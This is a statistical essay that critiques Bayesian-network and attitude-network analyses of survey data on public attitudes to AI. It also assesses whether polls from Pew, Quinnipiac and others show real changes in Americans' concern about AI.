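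This published method for learning DAGs from weighted data has produced encouraging results, but the tests were easier than analysing an attitude survey. The simulated samples contained 30% of the population, and the algorithm used each person's exact chance of selection, whereas Pew's weights also include adjustments for non-response that may be wrong. *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) calls the simulations somewhat limited because none had more than ten variables. Marella and Vicard leave multi-stage samples and a score-based version of the method to later work.

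Ballin, Scanu and Vicard (2005), in *Bayesian Networks and Complex Survey Sampling from Finite Populations*, had already combined DAGs with complex samples, but their purpose was to estimate how many people give each combination of answers.

### Five graphs from eight questions

Rafe and Das used a score-based method on eight items: concern or excitement about AI, expected personal benefit or harm, expected effect on daily life, control over AI, trust in AI with important decisions, worry about regulation, and confidence in the government and in industry to regulate AI.

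They first replaced each answer with a score on a normal scale. For each category, they took the share of people in the categories below it, added half the category's own share, and found the matching point on a normal curve. Applied to Pew's weighted percentages for confidence in the government, the formula gives:

| Answer | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% | −2.33 |
| Quite a bit | 5% | −1.70 |
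| Some | 22% | −0.92 |
| Not too much | 41% | −0.01 |
| None | 21% | 0.86 |
| Not sure | 9% | 1.70 |

The last row is a problem. Rafe and Das report up to six categories per item, which suggests they kept "not sure" as the sixth answer to the confidence questions. If so, someone who is unsure counts as having less confidence than someone who has none. This scoring could also create edges. Suppose the question about industry has the same shares, the same 9% of people are unsure about both, and everyone else's two answers are unrelated. The two scores would still correlate at 0.34.

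The concern question may have a similar fault. To compare years, Rafe and Das average its raw codes, which are out of order. They do not say whether they reordered the codes before drawing the graphs.

As a baseline, they learned one graph for all respondents. It has 12 edges, and the edge between confidence in the government and confidence in industry accounts for more than half of the total improvement in BIC. They allowed each item at most two incoming edges, so a graph of eight items can have at most 13. The graph may therefore look sparse because of that limit rather than because most attitudes are unrelated.

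Rafe and Das next looked for groups whose answers depend on one another in different ways. Their algorithm fits a DAG to each provisional group, uses each person's answers to recalculate their probability of belonging to each group, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. Someone with a 70% probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member when the algorithm fits that group's graph. Multiplying the 0.7 by the person's survey weight would be easy, but the penalty and the measures of uncertainty would also have to change. Rafe and Das call a fully weighted version an open problem.

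The first stage allowed up to ten groups and produced five. Five groups also performed best in a comparison of two to six groups on held-out data. The groups contain 1,801, 1,770, 551, 526 and 140 people. The three regulation questions are strongly connected in the first, third and fourth groups but not in the second.

The finding of five groups is less certain than this agreement suggests. When Rafe and Das changed a setting in the first stage to favour fewer groups, they found three. They also drew 20 new samples of 4,788 from their respondents, with replacement, and repeated the analysis on each. On average, these analyses found four groups and put 72.6% of people in the group that matched their original one, with a range of 48.6% to 90.9%. Within each analysis, people had an average probability of 97% of belonging to their most likely group, but that group often changed from one sample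 to the next.

### How far the edges moved

To see whether weighting matters, Rafe and Das drew four samples in which each respondent's chance of selection was proportional to their Pew weight, and repeated the analysis on each. They measured the overlap between old and new graphs with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both graphs by the number in either. They also counted the changes needed to turn one graph into the other, and made similar comparisons after changing the questions:

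| Change to the analysis | Groups found | Edge overlap | Changes per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling by weight (average of four) | 5.25 | 0.231 | 9.0 |
| Adding a second question on control | 6 | 0.229 | 8.8 |
| Dropping confidence in the government | 4 | 0.265 | 6.8 |
| Dropping confidence in industry | 4 | 0.152 | 6.5 |

Weighting changes the edges more than Rafe and Das suggest when they conclude that it "moves the solution moderately". The reference solution in their checks has 32 edges in five graphs, or 6.4 per graph. Two graphs of that size with an overlap of 0.231 share about 2.4 edges. If their edges were placed at random among the 28 pairs of items, they would share about 1.5, ignoring the directions of the arrows. The average of 9.0 changes is also more than the 6.4 deletions it would take to remove every edge from an average reference graph.

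The figures do not show that the weights caused the changes, because drawing a new sample alters a graph even if everyone has the same chance of selection. Drawing by weight adds to this noise. With a design effect of 1.44, the BIC rule would keep about 6% of the edges between unrelated items in a graph learned from one sample drawn by weight, compared with 0.4% in the original data. Separating the two effects requires the edge overlap for samples drawn without regard to weight. Rafe and Das report group agreement for their 20 unweighted samples, but not edge overlap. If that overlap were also about 0.23, weighting would probably have made little difference, whereas an overlap of 0.6 would mean that weighting mattered a great deal.

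The changes to the questions suggest that the method is fragile. Dropping an item can create edges even if the method is sound, because two items that were linked only through it become directly linked. Confidence in industry has five of the 12 edges in the single graph, so dropping it should change a lot. But confidence in the government has only one edge in that graph, and dropping it still left an overlap of just 0.265 in the group graphs. The number of groups fell from five to four, so much of the change may come from people moving between groups.

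The single graph was far more stable. Five of its 12 edges appeared in all 20 unweighted samples, and an average sample reproduced about ten of the 12. The two weakest edges both involved the concern question and appeared in 55% and 15% of samples. The strong edges of this graph are more reliable evidence of which AI attitudes go together than any edge that belongs to one group, although Rafe and Das did not test how weighting affects the graph.

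An analyst could learn more about the group graphs by first keeping everyone in their original group and relearning the edges with and without weights, then letting the groups change as well. Four samples are too few to judge any one edge. If an edge appears in half of all such samples, its observed frequency has a standard error of 25 percentage points across four samples, compared with 3.5 points across 200.

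### Putting uncertainty on an edge

Analysts can use replicate weights to estimate the standard error of a weighted partial correlation, just as they do for a regression coefficient. Replicate weights work better for the strength of a link than for its presence, because a tiny change in a correlation can move it across the BIC threshold. Reporting a link of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.017 is more informative than reporting that a link appears in 60% of the replicates.

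A Bayesian analysis can also use the weighted log-likelihood, producing a weighted pseudo-posterior that gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient. Williams and Savitsky (2019), in *Bayesian Estimation Under Informative Sampling with Unattenuated Dependence*, scale the weights to sum to the sample size and prove that, under certain conditions, the estimates approach the population's true values as the sample grows. One condition is that everyone in the population has a chance of selection, and another limits how far one person's selection can depend on another's. The proof does not show how many edges an algorithm would get right with 4,788 people.

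The range of simulated values has the wrong width, as the usual standard errors do in a weighted regression. *csSampling* (Hornby, Williams and colleagues, 2023) corrects this with replicate weights. If the uncorrected standard deviation is 0.014 and the survey standard error is 0.017, *csSampling* moves each simulated value about 20% further from the average. A coefficient can be adjusted this way because it can take any value, but an edge is either present or absent. The correction could therefore give better ranges for the strength of the edges in a graph the analyst has already chosen, but not for the choice of graph.

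Resampling lets analysts use methods that can't accept weights. *An Interpretable Single-Index Mixed-Effects Model for Non-Gaussian National Survey Data* (2025) uses the weights to create new samples that resemble the population, then fits a complicated model to US health data. Das and colleagues developed a related method for files that contain weights but no details of the sampling design. Rafe and Das's four weighted samples follow a similar idea, and with more samples an analyst could estimate how often each edge appears in a population-like sample. The analyst would still need to check the results on simulated surveys with a known graph, because the extra noise from resampling tends to add edges.

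### Predicting people left out

Rafe and Das's main evidence for their model is how well it predicts held-out respondents. They fitted the models to a random 80% of the sample and measured the squared error on the rest. The error was 0.675 for a single graph, 0.525 for groups without graphs, and 0.501 for the full model, which gives each group its own graph. The full model's error was 25.8% lower than the single graph's but only 4.6% lower than with grouping alone, so most of the gain came from the groups rather than from the edges inside them.

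Part of the gain may come from how they tested the models. According to their formulas, the model assigns a held-out person to groups using all eight answers, including the one it is about to predict. Suppose a question's scores follow a normal curve with a variance of 1, and the population has no groups. An algorithm that splits people at the average into two groups and predicts each group's average still cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.36. The single graph doesn't assign people to groups, so its error isn't reduced in this way. But if this were the only reason for the gain, six groups should have done better than five, and they did worse in the validation.

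The comparison with grouping alone is fairer because both models assign people to groups, but the difference is small. It comes from one random split with about 960 people in the test set, and Rafe and Das give no margin of error. Their sensitivity checks include a five-group solution whose smallest group had 447 people rather than 140. Its error was 0.512, which would reduce the gain over grouping alone from 4.6% to 2.5%.

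*svylearn* (Adetunji and Adetunji, 2026) presents software that accounts for the survey design when validating prediction models. It weights each person's error, which matters if a model works better for some groups than for others. If the error is 0.4 for four-fifths of the sample and 0.7 for the rest, the unweighted average is 0.46. If the two groups are equally large in the population, the weighted average is 0.55. The software also keeps everyone from the same sampled cluster, such as a neighbourhood, together in either the training set or the test set, so that the model can't do well on people in the test set just because it was trained on their neighbours. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, 95% intervals for the error contained the true value only 30.2% of the time with ordinary validation, compared with 95.0% with design-aware validation.

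The software predicts a single outcome and doesn't learn graphs, but one of its checks would also be useful for learning graphs. Adetunji and Adetunji change all the outcomes in a held-out set and confirm that the predictions for those people stay the same. Rafe and Das's method, as written, would fail this check, because changing a person's answer can change their group and therefore their prediction. Rafe and Das also calculated the category scores from the full sample before splitting it, though that probably matters much less.

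The gain from allowing groups is still the study's most robust result. The error was 0.641 with two groups, 0.585 with three and 0.512 with five, compared with 0.675 for the single graph. All four weighted samples produced at least five groups. Dropping either confidence question barely changed the error but changed most of the edges. Many different graphs therefore predict the answers about equally well, so a low holdout error is weak evidence for any particular edge. To find out how much of the 25.8% is real, Rafe and Das could assign each held-out person to a group using seven answers, predict the eighth, and weight the errors.

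## Reading the edges and arrows of a dependency graph

Even an edge that remains after weighting and resampling shows only that one answer helps predict another among people who gave the same answers to the other questions. An edge between trust in AI and worry about regulation doesn't show that changing someone's trust would change their worry, because an edge can appear between two answers that have no effect on each other.

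The prediction may also be very weak. The weakest partial correlation that BIC would keep in Rafe and Das's sample, 0.042, reduces the variance of the prediction errors by less than 0.2% (0.042²). A partial correlation of 0.15 reduces it by about 2%, and one of 0.5 by 25%. Readers can't see these differences in a diagram that draws every edge with the same thickness.

An edge also depends on the questions. The strongest edge in Rafe and Das's single graph joins confidence in the government to confidence in industry, and people may answer two such similar questions alike partly because of their format. *Pre-treatment consent framing shapes how laypeople evaluate CBT*, a study of attitudes to psychotherapy, warns that holding the other items fixed cannot remove an overlap in wording that is specific to one pair.

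### Three graphs that fit equally well

The first section's example of 400 people came with three possible explanations. Let A be people's concern about AI, B the effect they expect it to have on them and C their worry about too little regulation. The explanations then correspond to three graphs: A→B→C, A←B→C and A←B←C. Each graph is a recipe for calculating how many people give each combination of answers. For people who are concerned, expect harm and worry, the recipes are:

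| Graph | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A→B→C | Share concerned (0.5) × share of these who expect harm (0.8) × share of those expecting harm who worry (0.8) | 0.32 |
| A←B→C | Share expecting harm (0.5) × share of these who are concerned (0.8) × share of these who worry (0.8) | 0.32 |
| A←B←C | Share who worry (0.5) × share of these who expect harm (0.8) × share of those expecting harm who are concerned (0.8) | 0.32 |

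All three match the 128 people out of 400 in the data, and the same holds for the other seven combinations. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. Their BIC scores are identical at any sample size, so the direction of the published arrows may depend on something as trivial as the order of the columns in the data file.

In the fourth possible graph, A→B←C, concern and worry both affect what people expect and are otherwise unrelated. If each correlates at 0.6 with the expected effect, concern and worry correlate at zero overall but at −0.56 among people who expect the same effect. The data from the 400 people show no such pattern, which rules this graph out. An item like B, with two arrows pointing into it, is a collider. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent if they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only those whose two arrows start from items with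 no edge between them. A careful analyst draws an arrowhead only where every equivalent graph has it.

Colliders also complicate the meaning of a missing edge. In the fourth graph, A→B←C, there is no edge between A and C, yet they predict each other once B is fixed. *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2021) describes how to convert any DAG into an undirected graph that gives each combination of answers the same probability as the DAG does. Here, the conversion adds an edge between A and C. A DAG and an undirected graph of the same survey can therefore have different edges without either being wrong.

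### Edges between answers that don't affect each other

A general attitude can produce an edge between every pair of questions that measure it. Suppose that three questions each have a loading of 0.8 on a person's attitude to AI, and that no answer affects any other. Any two of them then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The partial correlation is:

partial correlation of A and B = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

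When all three correlations are 0.64, each partial correlation is 0.39, so all three edges appear. Holding the third answer fixed doesn't hold the attitude fixed, because the answer measures the attitude imperfectly. With eight such questions, all 28 partial correlations are 0.13, still three times the threshold for a sample of 4,788. Missing edges would count against this explanation if they reflected the data, but a limit on incoming edges like Rafe and Das's leaves edges out whether or not the explanation is right.

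Measurement error can also create a false edge. Suppose that A affects B and B affects C, and that each of these pairs has a correlation of 0.64, so that A and C correlate at 0.41. If the survey measured B perfectly, the partial correlation between A and C would be zero. If B has a reliability of 0.7, its observed correlations with A and C fall to 0.54, which is too low to account for all of the correlation between A and C. That leaves a partial correlation of 0.17, which the BIC rule would keep with as few as about 170 respondents. If all three questions have a reliability of 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.11. Single questions about AI may well be this unreliable, given how often people in the Annenberg survey changed their answers within months.

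Selection can link two traits that are unrelated in the population. Suppose that half of adults are keen on technology and half, independently, have a strong sense of civic duty. Either trait, or both, raises the chance of answering a survey from 2% to 6%:

| | Adults | Response rate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 2,500 | 6% | 150 |
| Keen on technology only | 2,500 | 6% | 150 |
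| Civic duty only | 2,500 | 6% | 150 |
| Neither | 2,500 | 2% | 50 |

Among respondents who are keen on technology, 50% have a strong sense of duty, compared with 75% of the rest. The odds ratio is (150 × 50) / (150 × 150), or 0.33, when it should be 1, and the correlation is −0.25. Taking part in the survey is a collider, and the analyst has held it fixed by looking only at respondents. The false link depends on how the traits combine to affect the response rate. If people with both traits had a response rate of 18%, so that each trait tripled the chance of answering, the odds ratio would be exactly 1.

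In all three cases, a larger sample makes the misleading edge more certain.

### A German network of views on regulation

Over three days in June 2023, the polling firm Forsa telephoned 1,506 people in Germany aged 14 or over for the federal government's press office. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used the answers to learn a Bayesian network, which is a DAG plus the probabilities of each item's answers given the answers to the items whose arrows point to it. The network has 22 items, including interest in AI, fear that AI will become uncontrollable, voting intention and views of the EU's AI rules, which were still a proposal.

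The search used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which replaces the ln n in the BIC penalty with 2. In a sample this size, it would add an edge between two unrelated yes/no questions by chance about 16% of the time, compared with 0.7% under BIC. Cremaschi and colleagues repeated the search on 2,000 resampled datasets and kept the edges that recurred often enough, which should remove many of the false ones.

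They also fixed some directions in advance by banning arrows from attitudes to demographic traits and voting intention, and from attitudes to items about exposure to AI, such as reading about it. Arrows within the demographic group were unrestricted, and the published graph includes arrows from education to age and from sex to age. Education can't change when someone was born, so the arrow from education to age can only mean that knowing people's education helps to predict their age.

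The most striking results are percentages of variance. Fear of uncontrollable AI "explains" 87.7% of the variance in views of whether the EU rules are too strict or too lenient. Those views in turn "explain" 28.6% of the variance in fear, although the graph has an arrow only from fear to views. These figures are Sobol indices:

Sobol index = variance in the expected answer due to one item / variance in the expected answer due to all the items

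Cremaschi and colleagues write the denominator as the variance of the answers themselves, but the method they cite, from Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, divides by the variance of the model's expected answer, which is usually far smaller. Only the smaller denominator fits the published probabilities. People who strongly fear uncontrollable AI have a 48% chance of calling the EU rules not strict enough, compared with 14% for those who somewhat disagree that AI will become uncontrollable. Together, the published probabilities imply that fear accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in views of the rules, however one scores the answers. The 87.7% is therefore a share of only the small part of that variance that the model can predict.

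In the other direction, views of the rules account for about 8% of the variance in fear. The link is about equally strong both ways, as expected of an association. The published percentages differ because the model has several other good predictors of fear, such as believing that AI spreads misinformation, so views of the rules account for a smaller share of what it can predict. The calculation begins by removing the arrows, so the indices contain no information about direction.

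The indices overlap, so they cannot be read as shares of influence. For awareness of the EU rules, the index is 70.0% for interest in AI, 26.6% for voting intention and 15.8% for searching for information about AI. With the remaining items, the total is about 176%. Each item's index includes whatever it shares with the others, so two copies of the same question could each score 100%. Interest and searching overlap because interested people also search more.

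The indices also depend on which items are in the model. For views of the EU rules, age has an index of 0.6% in the full sample and 85.1% in a second network, which covers people who see AI as a risk or as both a risk and an opportunity. The second network leaves out the question about uncontrollable AI, which had accounted for most of what the first could predict, and adds themes from open-ended answers. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how much more age matters to people who see risk. Cremaschi and colleagues suggest that removing influential items exposed the pattern. They could test whether the group or the questions made the difference by fitting a network with the same questions to both samples.

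The paper acknowledges that cross-sectional data limit causal conclusions and that its imposed order "cannot establish temporal precedence". Yet it calls some beliefs "drivers" of others and offers the network as a way to find the groups most responsive to policy initiatives. The data show which groups hold a view, but the groups that would change their view in response to a policy may be quite different.

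Several of the results are useful as descriptions. About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI, as did 73% of those who considered the EU rules too strict. Support was 94% among people who intended to vote for left-wing parties and 88% among those who favoured the right. Only 23% had heard of the EU rules, ranging from 7% of people with no interest in AI to 40% of the very interested. These are the model's estimates, and the paper mentions no survey weights, so small differences deserve caution. Most of the roughly 92% of respondents who gave a view of the rules had not heard of them before the survey, which raises doubts about those opinions.

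### Attitudes as networks of beliefs

Some psychologists argue that edges between attitudes often do reflect influence. In the Causal Attitude Network model, an attitude is a set of beliefs, feelings and behaviours that act on one another. *A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (2017) gives the example of a voter who feels hopeful about a candidate because she thinks he is honest, and who may also think he is honest because he makes her hopeful. A DAG can't represent this loop.

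The theory borrows its mathematics from the Ising model, which physicists developed to explain magnetism. Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017), in *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions*, write it as:

energy = −Σ τᵢxᵢ − Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

probability = exp(−β × energy) / Z

Each belief xᵢ is +1 if the person holds it and −1 if not. The first sum covers each belief's own tendency, τᵢ, and the second covers each pair, with ωᵢⱼ as the strength of the connection. β is the pressure to be consistent, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two beliefs have no tendency of their own and a connection of 0.5, 73% of people hold both or neither when β is 1, and 88% do when β is 2. More pressure for consistency produces stronger correlations. *Networks of Beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024) extends the model to include the influence of other people's beliefs.

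The rival view is that a latent attitude produces all the answers. Survey answers may be unable to decide between the two, as Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, proved for items with two options. Their simplest case is a network in which every item pulls equally on every other. The probability of a set of answers then depends on exp(s²/2), where s is the sum of the answers, apart from each item's own tendency. The proof uses an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac had applied to such networks:

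exp(s²/2) = average of exp(s × θ), where θ follows a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1

The right-hand side splits into one factor for each answer, so the answers are independent once θ is fixed. A latent-variable model assumes the same thing, with θ as the attitude. Each combination of answers has the same probability under the network as under the latent-variable model, so no sample, however large, can distinguish the two.

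Kruis and Maris extend the proof to networks with unequal connections, where the equivalent model may need several latent variables, sometimes nearly as many as there are items. A researcher may then prefer the network because it is simpler, even though both models fit equally well. They also show that selection can produce identical data if the items are unrelated in the population but people enter the sample only when their answers combine in certain ways.

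The explanations differ on what should happen when something changes only one belief. Other beliefs should change too if beliefs act on one another, but not if a general attitude produces them all.

### Are central items good targets?

Centrality measures how well connected an item is. One common version, strength, adds up the sizes of an item's partial correlations. The most central item may not be the best target for a campaign, because changing it may not change the others.

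But a latent attitude also produces central items. Suppose three questions have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on one attitude, and the answers have no effect on each other. The questions' strengths are 0.94, 0.78 and 0.48. The most central question is the best measure of the attitude, but changing people's answers to it would not change their answers to the other two.

The best-known evidence for centrality has the same limitation. Dalege and colleagues analysed the attitudes of 16,988 Americans to presidential candidates between 1980 and 2012, using ten beliefs and feelings about each candidate. The more central an item was, the more closely it tended to correlate with how people voted (r = 0.70). Centrality therefore helps researchers choose questions that predict votes. But the study did not try to persuade anyone, and an item that was simply a good measure of a general attitude would also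 be both central and predictive.

Experiments that tried to change one political attitude at a time give little support to the idea that change spreads widely to others. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) reports several. Of 144 tests for a change in an untargeted attitude, nine were significant at the 5% level, when about seven would be expected by chance. The published article put the average spillover at 1.4% of the direct effect, which a later *Errata* corrects to −1.7%, with a 95% interval from −8% to 6%. Yet in one experiment the attitudes correlated with one another at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, strongly enough to produce many edges in a graph.

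Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, report the opposite. In two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each, they estimated a network and registered predictions from it, then tried to change attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes changed too, typically more if they were closer to the targeted attitude in the network. This is the best evidence that a graph can help to forecast the effects of persuasion. However, neighbouring attitudes in a network are often about similar subjects, and a message about terrorism may directly affect views on related policies.

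In *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, the sociologist Keskintürk (2025) describes this kind of spread as "regularly tested, and rarely found". He adds that researchers tend not to publish failures to find it, so the literature may make it look more common than it is.

Network theory also implies that central attitudes should be hard to change, because they are connected to many others. Brandt and Vallabha (2023), in *Inter-attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes*, tested this in three experiments with nearly 3,500 American conservatives and liberals. Their messages changed attitudes in nine of twelve attempts, but central attitudes were no harder to change than others. So far, centrality has been a poor predictor of both which attitudes will change and what will happen if they do. These experiments were about politics, and the results may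 not apply to opinions on AI, which many people hold weakly.

Researchers studying other contested technologies also base advice on centrality. Smolinski, Januszewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Energy Acceptance in Poland*, surveyed 338 Poles once, by telephone, and drew a network of 22 items about energy and politics. They call political ideology "the central factor in shaping public acceptance" and recommend tailoring messages to the values of different groups. That may be good advice, but they didn't test any messages, and the network doesn't show that ideology shapes the other answers.

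### How much evidence an edge has

Many published edges are uncertain even as descriptions. *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026) reanalysed 293 networks from 126 papers. For each pair of items, it calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the edge exists than if it doesn't. A factor above 10 is strong evidence for an edge, and one below 1/10 is strong evidence against it. Fewer than 20% of the edges had strong evidence either way. About half had weak evidence, and a third had a factor between 1/3 and 3, which is inconclusive.

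Larger samples made it easier to tell whether an edge existed. An earlier version of *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* found that in networks with more than 70 respondents per possible edge, the data could settle this for more than half of the edges. Rafe and Das's single graph has 171 respondents for each of its 28 possible edges, while their largest group has 64 and their smallest has five. With 22 items there are 231 possible edges, so Cremaschi and colleagues had at most 6.5 respondents for each, and Smolinski and colleagues 1.5. The benchmark comes from a different type of network and is only a rough guide to these studies, but the last two studies fall far below it.

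A small sample makes missing edges especially hard to interpret. Smolinski and colleagues found no edge between believing that nuclear power is safe and thinking that its benefits outweigh its risks, and concluded that safety is not a central determinant of acceptance. But 82% of their respondents considered nuclear power safe, leaving only about 60 who did not. They also used the lasso, a method that shrinks weak links to exactly zero. *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”* warns that such a zero may mean only that there was too little information to include the edge.

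### What causal discovery can recover

Algorithms can sometimes learn the direction of influence from data collected once, if several assumptions hold. The survey must include every common cause of any two items, measure the items well and avoid selection that depends on them. The influences must not form loops, and separate effects must not cancel out. For example, knowing more about AI might directly raise enthusiasm by 0.3 but also raise concern by 0.6, with each unit of concern lowering enthusiasm by 0.5. These effects would cancel out (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0), so the PC algorithm would delete the edge between knowledge and enthusiasm after its first test.

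If the assumptions hold and the sample is large enough, the PC algorithm finds the right edges and every arrow that all the Markov-equivalent graphs share. Suppose that interest in technology and fear of losing one's job are unrelated, and that each correlates at 0.4 with how much AI news a person reads. Among people who read the same amount, interest and fear then correlate at −0.19. If reading the news caused both, they would correlate at 0.16 overall (0.4 × 0.4). Because they are unrelated overall, the algorithm draws arrows from interest and from fear into news reading.

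The first assumption is the hardest to defend in an attitude survey, because party loyalty, trust in institutions and general feelings about technology could affect almost any pair of answers. A related algorithm, FCI (fast causal inference), allows for unmeasured common causes and so supports fewer conclusions. In the news example, it would support only the conclusion that reading about AI affects neither interest nor fear. That could still help someone plan an information campaign, if the other assumptions hold.

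Other methods use the shape of the data to work out which way an arrow points. If A affects B along a straight line and the remaining variation doesn't follow a normal curve, the errors are independent of the predictor only when the analyst predicts B from A. Survey answers rarely follow a normal curve, but with three or four options, much of their shape comes from the questionnaire, so an arrow found this way might change direction if the pollster added an option.

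Facts from outside the survey are often a better guide to an arrow's direction. People's age comes before their opinions about AI, so an analyst can rule out an arrow from the opinions to age without any data. The analyst cannot order fear of uncontrollable AI and views of the EU rules in this way, because the German respondents reported both in the same phone call.

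## Judging claims that attitudes changed

Pew Research Center has now put its concern question to US adults six times, with the results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026):

| Survey | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
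| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

According to a chart title in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Americans "have grown more concerned about AI over time". Concern rose by 15 points, and 14 of those came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The title is true of the endpoints, but a reader could easily picture a steady climb.

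### Testing a two-point rise

The rise from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 is small enough to be chance. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points. The 2025 survey had about 5,000 respondents, so its margin would be about 1.7 with a design effect like Wave 152's. For two independent samples, the margin on the difference is:

√(1.8² + 1.7²) = 2.5

Both samples come from the same panel, so some people probably answered both surveys, which would make the comparison more precise. If half of the 2026 respondents had also taken part in 2025, and their two answers correlated at 0.5, the margin of error on the difference would be 2.2 points. Rounding adds to the doubt, because the unrounded difference could be between 1 and 3 points. The jump in 2023 is far too large to be due to chance, because even if both surveys had margins of 2 points, the margin on the difference would be only 2.8.

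Changes in Pew's methods don't explain the jump either. Pew reworded the question after 2021, but used the same wording in December 2022 and the summer of 2023. It conducted both of those surveys entirely online. Pew later added telephone interviews, which made up 4% of the sample in August 2024. Even if speaking to an interviewer had changed the concerned share among telephone respondents by 25 points, the overall share would have changed by only 1 point.

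In 2025, Pew also began weighting by past vote. Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in 2026. Shifting 2% of the weighted sample from one party to the other would therefore change the overall figure by about 0.1 percentage points. The effect of panel membership is harder to rule out. People who answer questions about AI every year may begin to pay more attention to it. Comparing long-standing members with new recruits is one way to check.

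Opinion about AI can change even when answers to one question stay the same. The share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center, a change well beyond sampling error. Gallup asked about the next ten years and found a rise from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a larger rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. But worries about AI don't all change in the same direction. After March 2025, YouGov found more concern about AI ending the human race, while the share expecting AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell.

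### Polls after the warnings of September 2026

Pew's latest data come from June 2026, before warnings about rogue AI agents set off a public debate in September. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) appeared on 29 October but uses the same June survey, so its results also predate the debate.

The best evidence on the effect of the warnings is a repeated question in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the end of September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. If the September poll was about as large as the March poll, which had 1,397 respondents, the margin of error on the difference is at least 3.7 points, so a large rise is unlikely. However, a debate about rogue AI may affect views of humanity's future more than views of daily life. In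 the September poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure.

Other polls from that autumn are harder to use. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults held that view in late September. In February, 63% had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). But 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while nearly everyone in the September poll gave an opinion. The share is almost unchanged among all respondents but falls 9 points, from 75% to 66%, among those with an opinion, and neither comparison is reliable.

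YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), published that month, reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. A gap between parties at one date is not evidence of a rise. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does compare dates. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Because the comparison starts three years earlier, it can't show what effect the September warnings had.

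Roser also includes an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". Comparing this survey with an earlier one that asked a different question would be a mistake. For example, 39% of Annenberg's respondents expected a negative impact on the country in the summer, and 53% of Quinnipiac's expected more harm than good in September. The 14-point difference could come from the questions rather than from a change in attitudes over those three months or so, because Annenberg offered a middle answer, which 35% chose. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare, which makes such comparisons tempting.

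### What the gaps of 2023 seemed to predict

An analyst with only one survey may treat differences between groups as a forecast. In the summer of 2023, 42% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 61% of those aged 65 or over. If each generation keeps its views, concern should fall slowly as young people replace old ones. For example, if new adults with the views of the youngest group replaced 5% of the adult population over three years, all from the oldest group, the overall share who are more concerned than excited would fall by 0.05 × 19, or about 1 percentage point.

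The age groups provide a clearer test. People aged 50 to 64 in 2026 were 47 to 61 in 2023, so about a fifth of them came from a group in which 48% were concerned and the rest from one in which 59% were. If they had kept their views, 57% of them would have been concerned in 2026. The same calculation for every group, assuming that new adults resemble other young people, gives:

| Age | Concerned in 2023 (%) | Forecast for 2026 (%) | Actual in 2026 (%) |
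|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42 | 42 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 48 | 47 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 59 | 57 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 61 | 61 | 59 |

The forecast is wrong by 13 points for the youngest group and 10 for people aged 50 to 64. Assuming that concern depends on age instead of generation doesn't explain the changes either, because each age group would then have stayed at its 2023 figure. A group with a fifth of the effective sample in 2026 has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain errors this large. Pew's headline is about the young, but concern fell just as steadily among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 56%, 52% and 47%. The rise among the young and the fall in this older group nearly cancel out in the national figure.

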